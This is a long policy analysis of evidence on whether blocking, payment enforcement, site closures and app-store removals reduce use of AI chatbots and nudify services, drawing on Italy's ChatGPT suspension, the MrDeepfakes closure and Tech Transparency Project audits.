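The strongest evidence for enforcement through payments comes from counterfeit software. Sellers delivered it by download, so it is a better comparison for nudify services than drugs or watches, which sellers had to ship. Shipping doesn't seem to have mattered much, though, since Levchenko and colleagues found no clear shortage of suppliers even for physical goods. The software sellers failed because they needed card payments and a determined company kept finding their accounts.

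It is less clear who would pursue nudify services this way. The software company had money, a commercial motive and a recognized right to complain about each sale. The women in the images usually have none of these, so a regulator or the card networks would have to keep making the test purchases. Nudify services may also find it easier than the software sellers did to operate without ordinary card accounts. Bitcoin was little use to those sellers in 2012, but booters later survived on cryptocurrency, and some nudify sites already take cards through cryptocurrency intermediaries. Closing their accounts should still drive away customers who won't go to the trouble of paying through cryptocurrency.

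Operators of nudify sites, like those of booters, tend to hold several domains, so domain seizures would probably affect both in much the same way. A seized site would probably lose some customers to competitors and return within a day or two with fewer visitors. Police would do better to seize many sites at once, including the largest, and to repeat the seizures within weeks.

The piracy results also support blocking many sites together, but pirates could watch the same films legally, while someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate has no lawful service to turn to. Blocking the sites that make these images might therefore lead more people to give up, or more to keep looking for another site. If a general chatbot were blocked, people would be more likely to switch to a rival.

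These studies are weak evidence about AI companies that intend to stay lawful, because the businesses they covered were already breaking the law and had little reputation to protect.

A free open-weight model is the hardest case because there is no merchant account to target. The nearest comparison is a pirated film, and the Megaupload case suggests that deleting the file is more effective than hiding links to it. Deletion may work less well for models, though, because someone who already has a copy can use it for years, whereas people who watch pirated films keep coming back for new ones.

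## What happened to AI use after network blocks and a site shutdown

Regulators have cut off chatbots in ways similar to the British blocks on pirate sites, and some AI companies choose not to serve certain countries. Researchers have measured AI use during Italy's 2023 suspension of ChatGPT and in countries where OpenAI does not offer it, such as China. They have also measured activity on other forums after MrDeepfakes, a leading site for sexual deepfakes, closed in 2025.

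### How blocking works

When someone visits a website, their device first looks up the site's numerical address through the domain name system, or DNS. Most people's lookups go to their internet provider, which can block a site by replying that the name does not exist or by returning the address of a warning page. DNS blocking is inexpensive and usually affects only the named site, but it fails if the device sends its lookups to another company.

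The device then sends its traffic to the numerical address, called an IP address. A provider can discard all traffic to that address, whichever lookup service the device used to find it. The site's operator can respond by moving to a new address. IP blocking also cuts off any other sites that share the address.

When a device and a site's server set up an encrypted connection, the device's first message usually includes the site's name in readable form. A provider with traffic-inspection equipment can read the name and break the connection. This lets the provider block one site without blocking others at the same address, but it has to examine every connection, and some newer browsers can encrypt the name too.

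In geoblocking, the service itself compares each visitor's IP address with a database of addresses by country and refuses those that appear to come from a given place. It may also require a phone number or bank card from a permitted country. Geoblocking covers customers of every internet provider at once, and the service can apply it to a single feature. An internet provider can't do that when the connection is encrypted, because it can't tell a request to undress someone from a question about homework. To stop people using Grok inside X, for example, a provider would have to block X. But geoblocking requires the operator's cooperation, which an authority can't count on from an anonymous nudify site.

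A VPN encrypts the user's traffic, including DNS lookups, so the internet provider can see only a connection to the VPN company's server. The website receives the address of that server, which may be in another country.

| Method | Who applies it | What it stops | Harm to lawful sites | Effect of a VPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNS blocking | Internet provider | Lookups of the site's name | Usually small | Bypasses it |
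| IP blocking | Internet provider | All traffic to an address | Large if sites share the address | Bypasses it |
| Traffic inspection | Internet provider | Connections that name the site | Usually small | Bypasses it, unless the provider also blocks VPNs |
| Geoblocking | The service | Visitors who appear to be in a given country | None | Bypasses the location check, but not phone or card checks |

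A government that wants its blocks to hold may therefore try to block VPNs too. Jones (2026), in *Lawmakers Can't Ban VPNs No Matter How Hard They Try*, argues that closing every workaround would take more identity checks, network surveillance and control over devices than most liberal democracies will accept. Russia is more willing to use such measures but has still had difficulty. According to Amir (2026), in *Russia drafted plans for AI that could block 95% of VPNs*, Russian officials drafted plans for an AI system to block 95 percent of VPNs, but the idea later disappeared from the national roadmap. The machine-learning filter that the system would have relied on is funded separately.

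### Lawful sites at the same address

IP blocking works poorly for sites behind a CDN, because a CDN often puts many customers' sites on the same few addresses. In Spain, for example, a Barcelona commercial court approved a scheme in December 2024 under which internet providers block addresses that the football league LaLiga links to pirated broadcasts. Some of these addresses belonged to Cloudflare, a CDN, and from February 2025 people in Spain lost access to unrelated, lawful sites during matches. Cloudflare and RootedCON, a Spanish cybersecurity conference, asked the court to annul its decision, but it refused in March 2025.

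Blocking nudify sites by IP address would block other Cloudflare customers too, since so many of the sites are behind Cloudflare. To avoid this, a regulator would have to use DNS blocking or traffic inspection, or persuade Cloudflare to drop the sites.

Kreimer's Pennsylvania example suggests that courts will rule against blocking that affects many innocent sites, but the Barcelona court left this scheme in place after the damage was known, so such blocks may last longer than that example implies.

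### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On March 30, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI disabled ChatGPT for users in Italy the next day, according to Fortune (2023), and had 20 days to comply or face fines. Italian internet providers did not block the service. The European Audiovisual Observatory, which tracks media law for the Council of Europe, also describes the geoblocking as OpenAI's own.

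On April 12, Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023) gave OpenAI until April 30 to meet the regulator's demands about transparency, the rights of users and non-users, and the legal basis for training on personal data. ChatGPT returned to Italy on April 28, after OpenAI responded to the regulator's concerns.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, treated the suspension as a natural experiment, an event that affects one group and leaves a similar group alone. They studied more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They measured how users' activity changed between the four working days before the suspension and the four working days after it, then compared the change in Italy with the change in Austria, France and Spain. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything common to all four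 countries.

On an average day, about 23 percent of the users produced something the researchers counted as output. After the suspension, that share rose by 0.6 percentage points in Italy relative to the other countries, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. But Italian users' daily likelihood of closing an issue, GitHub's term for a reported bug or task, fell by 0.45 percentage points, from an average of 1.4 percent.

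Less experienced users, whom Kreitmeir and Raschky defined as those with accounts opened in 2017 or later, seemed to do better without ChatGPT. They were 1.9 percentage points more likely to produce something on a given day, and project owners accepted more of their suggested changes. After the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes, the result on accepted changes remained strong, but the result on output was no longer significant. The researchers suggest that beginners may have been losing time to ChatGPT's faulty code.

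These findings replaced a more dramatic one from the same economists. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported that Italian developers' output fell by about 50 percent in the first two working days after the suspension began and then recovered. That figure came from some 8,000 users and referred to software releases, which are finished versions ready for others to download. It applied only to users who listed an employer or other organization, and their total activity on GitHub did not fall significantly. The 50 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to the suspension's effect.

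Neither version measured how many people stopped using ChatGPT. Steady output could mean that developers got around the suspension, that ChatGPT made little difference to their work in 2023, or that they used another tool, such as GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that kept working in Italy.

### Who got around the suspension

Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked for signs of evasion by comparing Italy with a weighted mix of other EU countries. On Monday, April 3, the first working day of the suspension, Italian search interest in VPNs rose by 52 points on a Google scale that measures searches for a topic relative to all searches in the country. The increase faded over the next three days and averaged about 21 points for the week. The economists interpret this as people searching for a way back to ChatGPT and finding one, but the same pattern would appear if people looked up VPNs and decided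 they weren't worth the trouble.

Kreitmeir and Raschky also measured the use of Tor, free software that hides a user's location by passing traffic through several volunteers' computers. The number of people connecting through Tor's publicly listed entry points barely changed, but the number using unlisted ones, called bridges, rose by 9 to 10 percent over the week. They suggest that people chose bridges to reduce the risk that ChatGPT would block them.

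That explanation does not fit a geoblock well. A bridge hides Tor use from the user's internet provider, which was not blocking anything. With or without a bridge, the traffic reaches ChatGPT from one of Tor's listed exit points. The increase may reflect the suspension, since some people probably chose bridges without knowing how they differ from ordinary Tor connections, but it is weak evidence that they reached ChatGPT.

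Comparing whole countries understates a block's effect on people who lose access, because some users evade it. If a share *c* of users evade the block and carry on as before, the comparison finds only 1 − *c* of that effect. If 40 percent evade it, a 10 percent fall in some activity among people who lose access appears as a 6 percent fall. *Beyond Code* (2025), another study of software developers during the Italian suspension, addressed this problem by using only the first week. It found that Italian searches for "VPN" rose significantly during the suspension and returned to their earlier level afterward. These searches came from the whole population, so they don't measure how many developers used a VPN.

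Italy's suspension of ChatGPT is better evidence of the regulator's influence over OpenAI than of its control over users. Anyone with a VPN could probably regain access within minutes, but OpenAI negotiated because it wanted to operate lawfully in Italy.

### Scientists in countries without ChatGPT

OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in several countries, including China, Russia and Iran. Early users needed an IP address and a phone number from a permitted country, and China added its own restrictions. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, tested whether these barriers kept scientists from using ChatGPT.

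Bao and colleagues could not see who had an account, so they looked for ChatGPT's style in the abstracts of preprints, papers that scientists post online before peer review. Early versions of ChatGPT overused words such as "delve" and "intricate". The researchers took thousands of abstracts written before ChatGPT's release, had ChatGPT polish them, and trained a classifier to tell the two versions apart. The classifier did better than two widely used commercial detectors, including on 70 published papers whose authors had declared using AI.

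By August 2023 the classifier detected ChatGPT use in about 22 percent of preprints from China and 11 percent of preprints from countries with legal access. The Chinese public had no legal access to a major chatbot until August 31, when Baidu's Ernie Bot became available.

Bao and colleagues also compared papers in the same field and month. They counted a paper as coming from a restricted country only if none of its authors had legal access. The table gives the difference in estimated ChatGPT use between papers from restricted countries and the rest.

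| Preprints | First ten weeks after ChatGPT's release | Full period, to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and medicine | No difference | 7.9 points higher in restricted countries |
| Computing, mathematics, physics and related fields | 2.1 points lower, not significant | 2.2 points higher in restricted countries |

In the first ten weeks, ChatGPT had no major public rival, so any AI help almost certainly came from it. But few scientists were using it yet, and the classifier wrongly flags some human writing, including between 2 and 4.5 percent of papers from before ChatGPT existed. With so little real use to detect, the restrictions could have halved it without a detectable change in the results. The later figures are more precise, but some of the AI writing may have come from other chatbots.

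The restrictions may have reduced AI use in China even though use was higher there. Chinese scientists who must publish in English have more reason than most to want a writing assistant, and more of them might have used one without the restrictions. To test this, Bao and colleagues compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language. Use was still 2.2 points higher in the restricted countries over the full period. The comparison helps, but over 80 percent of the preprints from restricted countries came from China, so it mostly compares China with a few neighbors, where pressure to publish might also differ.

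The study is good evidence that the restrictions failed to keep ChatGPT out of Chinese science. The most likely reason is that people could buy ways around them. Bao and colleagues describe a trade in approved accounts, foreign phone numbers and access through intermediary servers. A phone check is harder to evade than a location check, but a user has to evade it only once and can pay someone else to do it.

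Bao and colleagues acknowledge that people in other jobs might be less skilled than scientists at getting around restrictions or have less reason to try. They cite research on piracy suggesting that bans make access difficult enough to discourage casual users, even when professionals carry on.

The Italian and Chinese findings describe conditions in 2023, when many people had used only ChatGPT and had few comparable services to switch to. Today someone who loses access to one chatbot can open another or download an open-weight model. Blocking a single service would probably send fewer people to a VPN and more to a competitor, which neither study was designed to measure.

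### Grok in Southeast Asia and ChatGPT in Russia

In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia became the first countries to block Grok (Ng and Tarigan, 2026, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*). The Philippines announced a ban on January 15 and classified Grok's "undressing" feature as a cybercrime, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. The three governments said they would restore access once xAI and X complied with national law and strengthened their safeguards.

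The blocks lasted only a few weeks. ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) reported on January 26 that all three countries had restored access after X agreed to safety measures. That report seems to have been premature about Indonesia. *Indonesia restores conditional access to Grok AI following X Corp commitment* (Carmona, 2026) reported on February 3 that the Indonesian ministry had restored access under strict conditions after X gave written guarantees. According to Marketing-Interactive, the ministry said it would block Grok again if it found violations.

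This evidence consists of official statements and press reports. It shows that X made commitments while the blocks were in force, but it can't show how many people in the three countries stopped using Grok, switched to another image generator or started using a VPN. xAI was also under other pressure at the time.

Even blocks that some people could get around may have given the governments leverage. X presumably wanted its users in all three countries back, and the governments could offer to lift the blocks in return for written promises.

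Russian authorities may have blocked ChatGPT in September 2026, but this is not confirmed. From September 6, users in 27 regions, including Moscow and St. Petersburg, complained that ChatGPT's website and app would not load or that they could not sign in, according to The Moscow Times' *В России могли начать блокировку ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI had no global outage at the time, according to Antipov's *В России появились новые проблемы с доступом к ChatGPT* (2026), so a block is plausible.

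OpenAI already refuses to serve Russia, so most of the people who complained had presumably been using a workaround. A provider-level block, a crackdown on VPNs and stricter checks by OpenAI would look much the same to them. Complaints can show when access became harder, but not who made it harder or how many people found another way in.

### The closure of MrDeepfakes

MrDeepfakes hosted sexual deepfakes and a forum for people who made them. It opened in 2018, a week after Reddit banned its own deepfakes forum, so it was an example of displacement. In early May 2025 the site announced that a "critical service provider" had withdrawn permanently. The operator closed the site instead of replacing the provider.

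The site closed a week after the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones. The House vote on April 28 made the law almost certain because President Trump had already said he would sign it. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied what happened next on three other sites. They named only the message board 4chan and called the others Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors.

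The three sites host many kinds of pornography, and some of their sections are mainly for sexual fakes. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro counted new posts each week from November 2024 to September 2025. On Websites A and B, they also counted newly active contributors, people who had not posted in the previous two months. On 4chan, they studied a board where people ask others to find or make sexual images, and they could count only posts because users are anonymous.

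To estimate what would have happened without the vote and the closure, they built a synthetic control for each section on fakes, using a weighted mix of other sections on the same site. They chose the weights so that the mix followed the fakes section as closely as possible before April 28. Any gap between the two after that was the estimated effect.

| Site and section | Measure | Average weekly gap after April 28 | Rank in placebo test | *p*-value |
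|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 1st of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 | 0.018 |
| Website B, fakes | Posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, celebrities | Posts | −65 | 8th of 48 | 0.167 |
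| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 | 0.100 |

The increases were large on two of the sites. Website A's fakes section averaged about 1,570 posts a week over the whole study, and 4chan's request board averaged about 10,300. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read the opening posts of 1,000 threads on the request board and judged 86 percent to be requests for synthetic sexual images. Posters often described the people in the pictures as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates. The researchers counted replies as well as requests, so the 3,294 extra posts are not all requests.

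### What the placebo tests can show

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro used a placebo test to check whether the gap was unusual. They treated each ordinary section as if it had been affected on April 28 and built a synthetic control for it too. For every section, they divided the average squared gap after that date by the average squared gap before it. A high ratio means the section followed its control closely before April 28 and then moved away from it.

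For posts on Website A, the fakes section had a ratio of 79, the highest of 27 sections. If nothing unusual had happened to it, the chance of its ranking first would be 1 in 27, or 3.7 percent. On 4chan, the test ranked only 10 boards, so coming first gives a *p*-value of 0.10. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro count this as significant because no lower value was possible with 10 boards, but by the usual standard of 0.05 it is only suggestive.

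The test shows that a section changed more than its neighbors but cannot show why. AI image tools were spreading in 2025, so a section for AI-made images could have outgrown the others without any new law or closure. This is especially a concern on Website B, which had only recently introduced its AI-generated label. Posts there dipped slightly until mid-June and then rose sharply, more than a month after MrDeepfakes closed. Posts under the site's older "fakes" label stayed close to their control. Some of the change may also come from users labeling their images differently.

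Website A has the opposite timing problem. Its fakes section began to diverge from its control in mid-March, before the House vote. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users may have anticipated the American law or reacted to Britain's Online Safety Act, which required sites to complete a risk assessment by March 16. When they moved the start date back to March 16, the average gap in posts stayed about the same, at 763 a week, but the ratio rose from 79 to 635.

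They take the similar gap as a sign that the result is robust. The ratio rose because the weeks of early growth no longer counted as part of the "before" period, so the section now appeared to have followed its control closely until mid-March. The change therefore seems more likely to have started in March, when MrDeepfakes was still running, than in late April or May.

An attack complicates 4chan's figures. It took the whole site offline on April 14, and the site came back on April 25, three days before the House vote. Its boards took until about May 19 to return to their earlier levels, so the start of the "after" period mixes any effect of the vote with the site's recovery. The request board was below its control before the outage and rose well above it afterward. People may have saved up requests while the site was down, but a backlog would hardly explain an increase that lasted for months.

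Even without these problems, the study could not separate the effect of the vote from that of the closure. They came a week apart, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro deliberately treated them as one event. The law might have deterred some people while the closure sent others to new sites, and the study would show only the combined effect. Its results do suggest that the two events together did not greatly reduce posting on these three sites. The researchers also saw no sign that the sites were removing this material. Website B's administrators said they would follow Britain's age-check rules but encouraged users to get a VPN.

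### Did the total rise?

Growth on the surviving sites does not show that there were more sexual deepfakes overall. Suppose MrDeepfakes had 1,000 posts a week and its competitors gained 600 a week after it shut. The competitors would have grown even though the total fell by 400. To measure the overall change, researchers would have to subtract the posts that disappeared with MrDeepfakes and add those that moved to places they were not watching, such as private chat groups. Some of the new posts may have been old material that people uploaded again after losing the original copies, which spreads the harm but creates no new images.

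Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro argue that there was "clear net growth", because each of the three sites had more activity in the study's one year than MrDeepfakes had in seven. But this comparison of size doesn't show growth, since all three sites could already have been larger than MrDeepfakes before it closed.

Their figures suggest that former MrDeepfakes contributors did not account for most of Website A's growth, unless MrDeepfakes was far busier in its last months than its average suggests. MrDeepfakes averaged about 134 posts a week over seven years (48,734 in total), while Website A alone gained 737 a week, more than five times as many. MrDeepfakes had 1,880 people who had ever posted images or video. Website A gained 111 newly active contributors a week, or about 2,560 over 23 weeks, though some of those were probably the same people returning after a break.

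This makes it more likely that total posting increased, but it weakens the case that the closure caused the increase. The extra posts may have come from people who had only watched videos on MrDeepfakes and then began posting elsewhere, or from people who had never used it. The wider spread of AI tools would explain the second group's posts as well as the shutdown would.

The study has no data on how many people viewed the images on any of the sites. It counts a video as one post whether 10 people or 100,000 people watch it. Closing MrDeepfakes removed a large, well-known collection that anyone could find through a search engine, and its visitors may not all have found another, so viewing could have fallen while posting rose. The size of the audience matters a great deal to a woman whose face was in one of those videos, and so does whether someone uploaded the video again.

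## What happened to AI apps removed from app stores

The Italian suspension and the MrDeepfakes closure each cut people off from a whole service. Delisting an AI app is milder and should reduce use only slowly, but it may persuade a company to change its behavior. Information on the cases since 2024 comes mostly from press reports and official statements, with little data on use.

| Case | Who acted | What left the stores | What still worked | What the service did next |
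|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, United States, 2024 | Apple | The US App Store listing | Google Play, installed copies | Released a new version in 2025 |
| DeepSeek, Italy, January 2025 | Unclear, a day after the privacy regulator's questions | Both Italian listings | The service itself | Denied that European law applied to it |
| DeepSeek, South Korea, February 2025 | DeepSeek, under pressure from the privacy regulator | Both Korean listings | Website, installed copies | Changed its privacy terms and returned in April |
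| DeepSeek, Germany, June 2025 | Berlin's data protection commissioner | Apparently nothing | Everything | Carried on |
| Grok, January 2026 | Senators and campaigners in public, Apple in private | Nothing | Everything | Restricted image editing |
| Nudify apps, January 2026 | Apple and Google, after an outside audit | 27 App Store and 31 Google Play listings | Dozens of similar apps | Some developers added filters |
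| Talkie, worldwide, November 2026 | Apple | All 51 national App Store listings | Google Play, website, installed copies | Made no public comment at first |

### DeepSeek in three countries

DeepSeek's chatbot left the Italian and South Korean app stores within three weeks of each other, and the company reacted very differently in each country. On January 28, 2025, Italy's Garante asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it stored the data. The next day the app was missing from both Italian stores. DeepSeek told the Garante that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, and on January 30 the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data.

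People in Italy evidently kept using DeepSeek. In June 2025 the country's competition authority opened an investigation into whether the company warned users clearly enough that its answers could be false, which would have made little sense if Italians could no longer reach the service.

In South Korea, DeepSeek suspended downloads itself. Because installed copies would keep working, the privacy regulator advised users to delete the app or avoid entering personal information. The app returned to the Korean stores on April 28 with a privacy policy that addressed Korean law. The suspension let the regulator offer DeepSeek a return to the stores in exchange for changes. Italy's regulator could have made a similar offer, but DeepSeek denied being subject to the law there.

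DeepSeek had 1.2 million Korean users in one week in January, before the suspension. That figure is a poor baseline for measuring the suspension's effect, because DeepSeek was front-page news around the world at the time and use would probably have fallen by spring anyway.

In May 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to stop unlawfully sending German users' data to China or to withdraw its app. DeepSeek did neither, so on June 27 Kamp reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to review such notices but lets them decide whether to act. Google said it was reviewing the notice. Neither company appears to have removed the app in the months that followed, so the attempt seems to have failed without DeepSeek having to evade anything.

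### Talkie's two removals

Apple has removed MiniMax's companion chatbot Talkie twice. The first removal, in 2024, was from the US store. Chen reported in *Chinese-owned Character.ai rival vanishes from US App Store* that Americans who already had Talkie could still use it and that Google Play still offered it. Talkie's team blamed "technical reasons" and promised a quick fix. According to Faisal, Apple had pulled the app over objectionable user-created material, and MiniMax released a new version in 2025.

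The first removal does not seem to have done MiniMax much harm. In the prospectus for its Hong Kong stock listing, MiniMax reported that its average monthly users rose from 19.1 million in 2024 to 27.6 million in the first nine months of 2025, and its paying users from about 650,000 to 1.77 million. These totals cover all of the company's products, including a video generator and Xingye, the Chinese version of Talkie, so Talkie could have lost many of its American users while the other products grew.

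The second removal was much wider. Between November 17 and 18, 2026, Talkie disappeared from all 51 national App Stores that carried it. Its 11 million monthly users in October included people on the website, so the figure does not show how many depended on an iPhone. By early December, too little time had passed to measure a slow decline in users.

MiniMax may also have less reason to meet Apple's demands than it did in 2024. Its chatbots Talkie and Xingye brought in more than 60 percent of its income that year, according to The Express Tribune's *Apple pulls MiniMax AI chatbot from App Store over child safety concerns* (2026). The company has since shifted toward AI models for businesses and stopped publishing the chatbots' share of revenue. If that share has fallen, returning to the App Store is worth less to MiniMax.

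Some people who would have installed Talkie will probably choose another companion app. After Character.AI, a rival with millions of users, introduced age restrictions in 2025, banned users looked for services with fewer restrictions, and developers launched dozens of small chatbot sites (Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2026). One developer admitted to the Bureau that users were sending sensitive messages that the site did not yet encrypt. Fewer people should move after Apple's removal of Talkie, because it affects only new users on Apple devices, while Character.AI banned people who were already using its service. But those new users include children, and a small site run by one person is unlikely to protect them better than Talkie.

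### Apple's threat to Grok

X and Grok both stayed in the app stores in January 2026, although three Democratic US senators and a coalition of women's and advocacy groups publicly asked Apple and Google to remove them. X went beyond its subscribers-only limit and said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of people to show them in bikinis or other revealing clothes. The Tech Transparency Project's *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, which covers these events, dates from late January, when both apps were still available. Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Offer ‘Nudify’ Apps Despite Policies Against Them* (2026) describes the project as the research arm of the nonprofit Campaign for Accountability.

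If Apple had carried out its private threat to remove Grok from the App Store, people could still have used it on the web and through X. But xAI would have lost new iPhone users and perhaps subscriptions sold through Apple. Blocking some image requests probably did the company much less harm. A threat of removal can therefore work even when removal would leave the service running.

The Tech Transparency Project's *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*, published in April, found that Grok's iPhone and Android apps both refused to remove the clothes from women in uploaded photos. If xAI had been responding only to Apple, it could have changed just the iPhone app. Changing both is what one would expect if xAI was also responding to investigations by Britain's media regulator, the European Commission and California's attorney general, and to national blocks in Southeast Asia. But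 xAI may simply have found it easier to use one filter everywhere, so the test does not rule out Apple's threat as the main cause.

The restrictions did not cover everyone who used xAI's technology. The researchers also tested a chat app in Apple's store that warned users it might send their pictures to xAI. When they asked it to show a clothed woman topless, it did. The developer, in Tokyo, said he used Grok for images and did not know it could produce such content. He tightened the moderation settings, renamed the app and raised its age rating from 16 to 18, but kept using Grok. Apple's pressure on xAI could improve xAI's own app without affecting other apps that bought access to the same model. Apple could press each of those developers separately, but it would have to find them first, and it has no such leverage over websites that use the model.

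### Smaller developers who stayed in the stores

Apple's warnings to smaller developers are more evidence that threats of removal can work. In January the company told CNBC that it had removed 28 of the apps on the Tech Transparency Project's list and warned other developers that they risked removal too. The project then retested three apps that had produced nude images or videos in January. By the spring none of the three would do so, though each would still put a clothed woman in a bikini.

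The project counted the bikini images as violations of Google's ban on apps that degrade or objectify people, but Google may read its rule more narrowly. The lawyer for another app, whose templates showed women in bikinis, said Google investigated the app after the January audit and found it fully compliant. Developers seem to have changed their apps just enough to satisfy the stores.

Developers gave up little by making these changes. A Polish company whose dress-up app had produced a topless image released an updated Android version with stronger filters the same day it replied to the researchers, and said the iPhone version would take longer. Undressing people was a small part of what that app offered, or an accident, so blocking it did little harm to the business. The operator of an app built to undress people would lose the whole business by complying. The threat of removal should therefore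 work on general photo editors and chatbots, but operators of dedicated nudify services have more reason to find another way to reach customers.

Publicity may have influenced developers as much as the stores did, because the researchers contacted them directly and published their apps' names. The retests also covered only apps still available in the spring, so they would miss a developer who left the store and continued on the web.

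### What three audits found

The Tech Transparency Project tested the stores three times in 2026, using AI-generated pictures of fictional women. In January, researchers searched for words such as "nudify" and "undress" and also tried apps from a CNBC list. They uploaded a picture of a clothed woman and asked each app to undress her or put her face on a naked body. They found 55 apps in Google Play and 47 in the App Store that could do so, or 64 different apps, since 38 were in both stores.

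The Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (October 2026) used accounts registered to a 13-year-old boy, half of them with parental controls on.

| Audit | How researchers searched | Apps they counted | What the stores did |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Nudify-related words and a list from CNBC | 47 in the App Store, 55 in Google Play | Apple removed 27, Google 31 |
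| April | Top ten results for each of seven search terms | 18 in the App Store, 20 in Google Play | Apple removed 15, Google seven |
| October | First 15 results for each of 14 search terms, on a 13-year-old's accounts | 135 in total | Google suspended violating apps, Apple also rewrote its rules |

Apple and Google each removed more than half of the apps on the January list, most within days. Less than three months later, about 40 percent of the apps that came up in the April searches could still undress women or show them scantily clad. Some of these were apps from January that had since stopped producing nudity, so that figure slightly understates how effective the stores' clean-up was.

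In April the stores were also helping people find these apps. When researchers typed "AI NS" into Apple's search box, it suggested "image to video ai nsfw", which led to several nudify apps. Apple's suggestions led to nine such apps and Google's to two. Both companies also ran advertisements for nudify apps in the search results. Neither company answered when the Tech Transparency Project asked why, but Google said it had suspended many of the apps and that enforcement was continuing.

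By October, both stores had partly fixed this by blocking searches for "nudify", "undress", "deepnude" and "deepfake". This agrees with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's finding in June that its search terms no longer brought up nudify apps. But blocking those terms did not hide apps that appeared in other searches. Researchers still found 135 apps that way, including through ordinary searches such as "AI photo editor" and "AI try on".

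The three audits cannot show whether the problem grew. The apps in the January audit had 705 million downloads in total, those in April 483 million and those in October 5.5 billion. The October total is larger at least partly because researchers looked further down the search results and used everyday terms, which bring up popular photo and video apps. Most people who installed those apps may never have tried to undress anyone.

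In the October audit, apps still worked on the test phones after Apple and Google removed them from their stores. Apple's page about neglected apps does not cover apps removed for abuse, but the audit and the Talkie case suggest that installed copies of those apps also keep working. A teenager who has already installed a nudify app can therefore keep using it, at least at first, after the store removes it.

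### San Francisco's demand

In July 2026 San Francisco's city attorney sent Apple and Google letters demanding that they remove 13 face-swap apps that could make nude images of real people, eight from the App Store and five from Google Play. According to MacRumors' *Apple and Google Hit With Demand to Pull AI 'Nudify' Apps*, the city attorney's office also wanted both companies to cut ties with the developers and stop taking a share of in-app payments. It argued that the companies were in effect "aiding and abetting" the sale of explicit deepfakes.

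Google said it had deleted hundreds of apps with nudify features, including the five in the letter. Apple said it had removed three of its eight and was closing their developers' accounts. It said it had also told the developers of four others to fix violations or face removal. Closing an account forces the developer to start again under a new name, but this helps only if the store recognizes developers who return.

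The letters suggest that a public authority can get results on particular apps within days. They are weaker evidence about the market, since 13 apps is few compared with the 135 that researchers found three months later.

### Apps that change after review

Some nudify apps stay in the stores because reviewers never see what they do. In November 2026 WIRED described a network of more than 400 apps and domains, many of which posed as everyday services such as language lessons or workout coaches. Bot Mutiny's *Nudify Apps Network* (2026), a summary of the investigation, describes how each app contacted the operator's server on installation, and the server controlled whether the user saw the innocent version or a hidden page for making sexual deepfakes. One apparent trigger for the hidden page was arriving from one of the operator's advertisements on Facebook or Instagram, so a reviewer who opened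 the app in the ordinary way would have had no reason to reject it.

Apple removed 19 of the apps after WIRED asked about them. The company said the apps "complied with our rules when we reviewed them" and that the developers later swapped in pornographic content. It said it had suspended tens of thousands of apps over the past year for this tactic, which it calls bait-and-switch. Google did not comment, but it had removed most of the apps before WIRED contacted it.

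The operator seems to have treated the apps as disposable. Paul Bouchaud, a researcher at the nonprofit AI Forensics, found that the operator was at one point registering about 30 new app websites a week. Apple's 19 removals equal less than a week of registrations at that rate, though registering a website is easier than getting an app through review.

Disguise made it harder for the apps to reach customers. In September, 27 of them were in Google Play, with a little over 350,000 downloads in total. One app accounted for more than 100,000 of those, and the others averaged roughly 10,000 each. The 64 apps in the January audit averaged 11 million. Many of those were general photo and video tools that had been in the stores for longer, so the gap exaggerates the effect of the disguise. But an app that poses as a workout coach cannot attract people who search a store for a nudify tool, so this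 operator reached them through tens of thousands of explicit advertisements on Meta's platforms.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, could have cut off much of the network's supply of new users. In 2025 it banned the company behind the network from advertising, but the advertisements continued because Meta, like the app stores, missed the same operator under new names. After WIRED shared the list of domains, Meta acted against 11,600 advertising accounts.

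Reviewers also missed apps that did not use bait-and-switch. Many of the apps in the Tech Transparency Project's audits were openly sold as AI image editors or face-swap tools, and researchers got nude images from them by simply asking. Others displayed sexual templates on their home screens. To catch a weak filter, a reviewer would have to try abusive prompts and repeat the test whenever the developer changed the underlying model. Age ratings are no safeguard either, because both stores base them on the developer's own description of the app. Google says a separate body, the International Age Rating Coalition, sets the ratings in its store.

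Three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked for comment on its October findings, Apple explicitly banned apps that generate "nonconsensual intimate imagery". It also tightened its rule against hidden features. The new wording makes removals easier to justify, but a reviewer still has to find the hidden feature.

### Whether the stores' commission matters

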